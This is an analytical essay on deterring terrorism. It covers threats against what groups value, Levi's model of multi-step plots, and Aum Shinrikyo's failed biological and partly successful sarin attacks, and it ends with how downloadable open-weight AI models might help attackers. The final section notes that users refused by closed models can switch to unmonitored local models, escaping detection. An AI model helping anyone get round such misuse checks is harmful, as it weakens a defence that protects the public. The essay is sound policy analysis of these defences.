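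### Threatening what terrorists value

Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero studied hijackings from 1931 to 2003 and found that metal detectors and stronger enforcement reduced them. The reduction was clear for hijackings without a terrorist motive, such as those for ransom or transport to Cuba, but not for terrorist hijackings.

Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argue in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that governments can deter many terrorist groups. Sceptics usually object that terrorists are irrational, are willing to die, or have no known location to retaliate against. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that people willing to die for a cause still care what happens to it. A government can therefore threaten to set back a group's political goals unless the group shows restraint.

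Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. The Front wanted a settlement with the Philippine government and had good reason to keep the United States out of the conflict. Both governments could therefore discourage it from helping international terrorists, even though neither could easily destroy it. But if the United States had attacked the Front whether or not it helped the terrorists, the Front would have had little reason to refuse to help them.

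They also point out that a terrorist network includes people who are less committed than the attackers. A financier may have a business and a family to protect, and a government that shelters a group has territory. A company that rents computing power to a group or sells it laboratory equipment would also have something to lose. Threatening such supporters can make an attack harder even if the attackers fear nothing.

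American police have tried a similar approach with street gangs. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, officers met gang members and warned them that any serious violence would get the whole gang prosecuted for every offence the law allowed. Nagin reports that evaluations of such programmes reached varied conclusions, and that later assessments of one well-known case found much smaller effects than the first reports did.

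This strategy works only against a group that can control its members and wants something a government can withhold. A government has no acceptable bargain to offer a lone attacker or a group whose aim is mass death, so it has to make their plots fail.

### Plots with many steps

Michael Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) argues that defences can be effective together even if each would be easy to defeat alone. A group has to obtain nuclear material, build a weapon, transport it and set it off, and may fail at any stage. Critics often dismiss a defence because a clever group could get round it, but Levi objects that this assumes the group will make no mistakes anywhere else.

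Suppose a plot has five independent steps, all of which must succeed. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the plot has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). If defences reduce each step's chance to 60 percent, the plot's chance falls to 8 percent. Reducing each step's chance by a quarter therefore reduces the plot's chance by about three-quarters.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

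| Assumption | Chance that the plot succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each step has an 80 percent chance | 33 percent |
| Each step has a 60 percent chance | 8 percent |
| Each step has a 60 percent chance, and the group can retry each failed step once | 42 percent |
| Half of all groups have a 90 percent chance at every step, and half have a 30 percent chance | 30 percent on average |
| Three steps have a 60 percent chance, and the other two are certain to succeed | 22 percent |

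Giving a group a second try at each step more than cancels the benefit of the defences. Detection is so valuable partly because it prevents second tries. A hidden group loses some time if a batch of material doesn't work, but its plot ends if buying the ingredients leads the police to it.

The fourth row matters because a group that is skilled at one step is probably skilled at the others. A group with good scientists and strict discipline will probably do well throughout. The average chance of success at each step is still 60 percent, but almost all the successful plots come from the better groups. A defence's success against typical plotters may therefore be weak evidence that it would stop the most capable ones.

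Levi also thinks that many groups fear failure, since a failed attack wastes scarce people and money and can expose the rest of the organisation. A defence can therefore deter a group as well as obstruct it, but only if the group knows its odds of success are poor and cares about failing.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is a hard test of these ideas. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was approaching. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists, and commonly cited estimates put its wealth at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also had its own buildings and years to work.

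Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme still failed. From 1990 the cult several times released what it believed were deadly agents, and nobody is known to have died from them. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, found that chemical weapons were more accessible to the cult than biological ones. The cult killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where thousands more were injured. Even these attacks killed far fewer people than the cult had hoped, because it had trouble producing and delivering the sarin.

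Aum's case supports Levi's point that a rich group with qualified staff can fail at steps that look easy on paper. However, Aum was held back mostly by technical difficulty and its own mistakes, and the police did little to hinder it until 1995. Aum could also learn from its failures and switch from biological to chemical weapons, much as Pakistan turned to uranium when its plutonium route was blocked. Modeling Aum's effort as five independent steps with one attempt at each would therefore have underestimated the danger.

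Aum also fits Nagin's findings about certainty. Japan had the death penalty, but Aum's leaders had good reason to think they could kill without being caught. In 1989, members of the cult murdered a lawyer who opposed it, along with his wife and baby son, and police did not solve the case for almost six years. After the Matsumoto attack, police at first suspected an innocent local man.

By early 1995 the cult knew that police were closing in, and Asahara ordered the subway attack largely to disrupt the investigation. Police raided the cult's buildings two days after the attack. The threat of arrest did not deter Asahara and may have determined when he attacked. But it also forced the cult to prepare its sarin in a hurry, which probably saved lives. A government that discovers such a group needs to act quickly, because a group that expects arrest has little left to lose by attacking.

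### What a downloaded model leaves to be done

Aum Shinrikyo had to assemble its own experts. A group today can avoid the cost of developing an AI model by downloading an open-weight one that is only months behind the frontier. It still needs chips to run the model, people skilled enough to use its answers, and the materials for an attack, and it has to get all of these without being detected.

Compute is the least promising of these to restrict. At the prices AISI estimated for the cheapest open-weight models, a small group could afford hundreds of attempts at a network attack. Raising the price tenfold would deter hardly anyone who wanted to cause a disaster.

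Skill is a larger obstacle, but it is uncertain how much of it a model can replace. A model can explain a published method and suggest why an experiment failed. It is less able to supply the hands-on skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi found important in weapons work, or to stop a leader like Asahara from choosing staff for their loyalty. In computer crime, a model may do much of the work itself, because the whole task takes place on computers.

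Sytsma's advice to protect the inputs that turn a capability into harm is more useful against biological and chemical weapons than against cyberattacks, because materials matter mainly in physical attacks. The nearest equivalent in a cyberattack is the weakness in the victim's software, and fixing it removes an input that every attacker needs.

AI may reduce a group's risk of exposure more than it reduces any other deterrent. Each specialist a group recruits could be an informant, and each request for advice could arouse suspicion. A group that gets its advice from a model running on its own computer needs fewer recruits and consults fewer people, so police would have fewer chances to find it before it started buying materials.

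Suppose a model makes success certain at two of the steps in the five-step example and leaves the other three at 60 percent. The chance that a plot succeeds rises from 8 to 22 percent, as in the last row of the table. To bring it back to 8 percent, defenders would have to cut the chance of success at each of the other three steps to about 43 percent. Without those cuts, if ten groups made independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 55 to 91 percent. Cheaper access could also increase the number of groups that try.

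Nagin's idea of sentinels suggests adding detection at companies that sell dangerous biological materials or run closed AI models, since they deal with many customers and can refuse a suspicious request before any harm occurs. Visible checks of this kind are more likely to deter than a long prison sentence after an attack. In the street experiments, concentrated patrols did not simply move crime to nearby areas, but customers can move more easily online. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized booters had visited more than one of them, and a user refused by a closed model can switch to an open-weight one. Checks on biological materials are harder to avoid if every supplier carries them out.

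These conclusions all rest on evidence about people who were not using AI. Nagin's best evidence concerns street crime and unpaid fines, the DDoS studies cover customers who mostly wanted to win games, and Trager, Zagorcheva and Levi wrote long before anyone could download a capable language model. Laboratory trials can test whether a model helps a novice with a particular task, but volunteers do not have to hide from the police, buy restricted materials or keep a conspiracy together. Estimates of how much AI would help a group like Aum therefore depend heavily on judgement.

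Better records of misuse would fill only part of the gap. Companies that run closed models can detect some of the people who try to misuse them and count how many they refuse, but they cannot tell how many of those people gave up and how many switched to an unmonitored model on their own computers.
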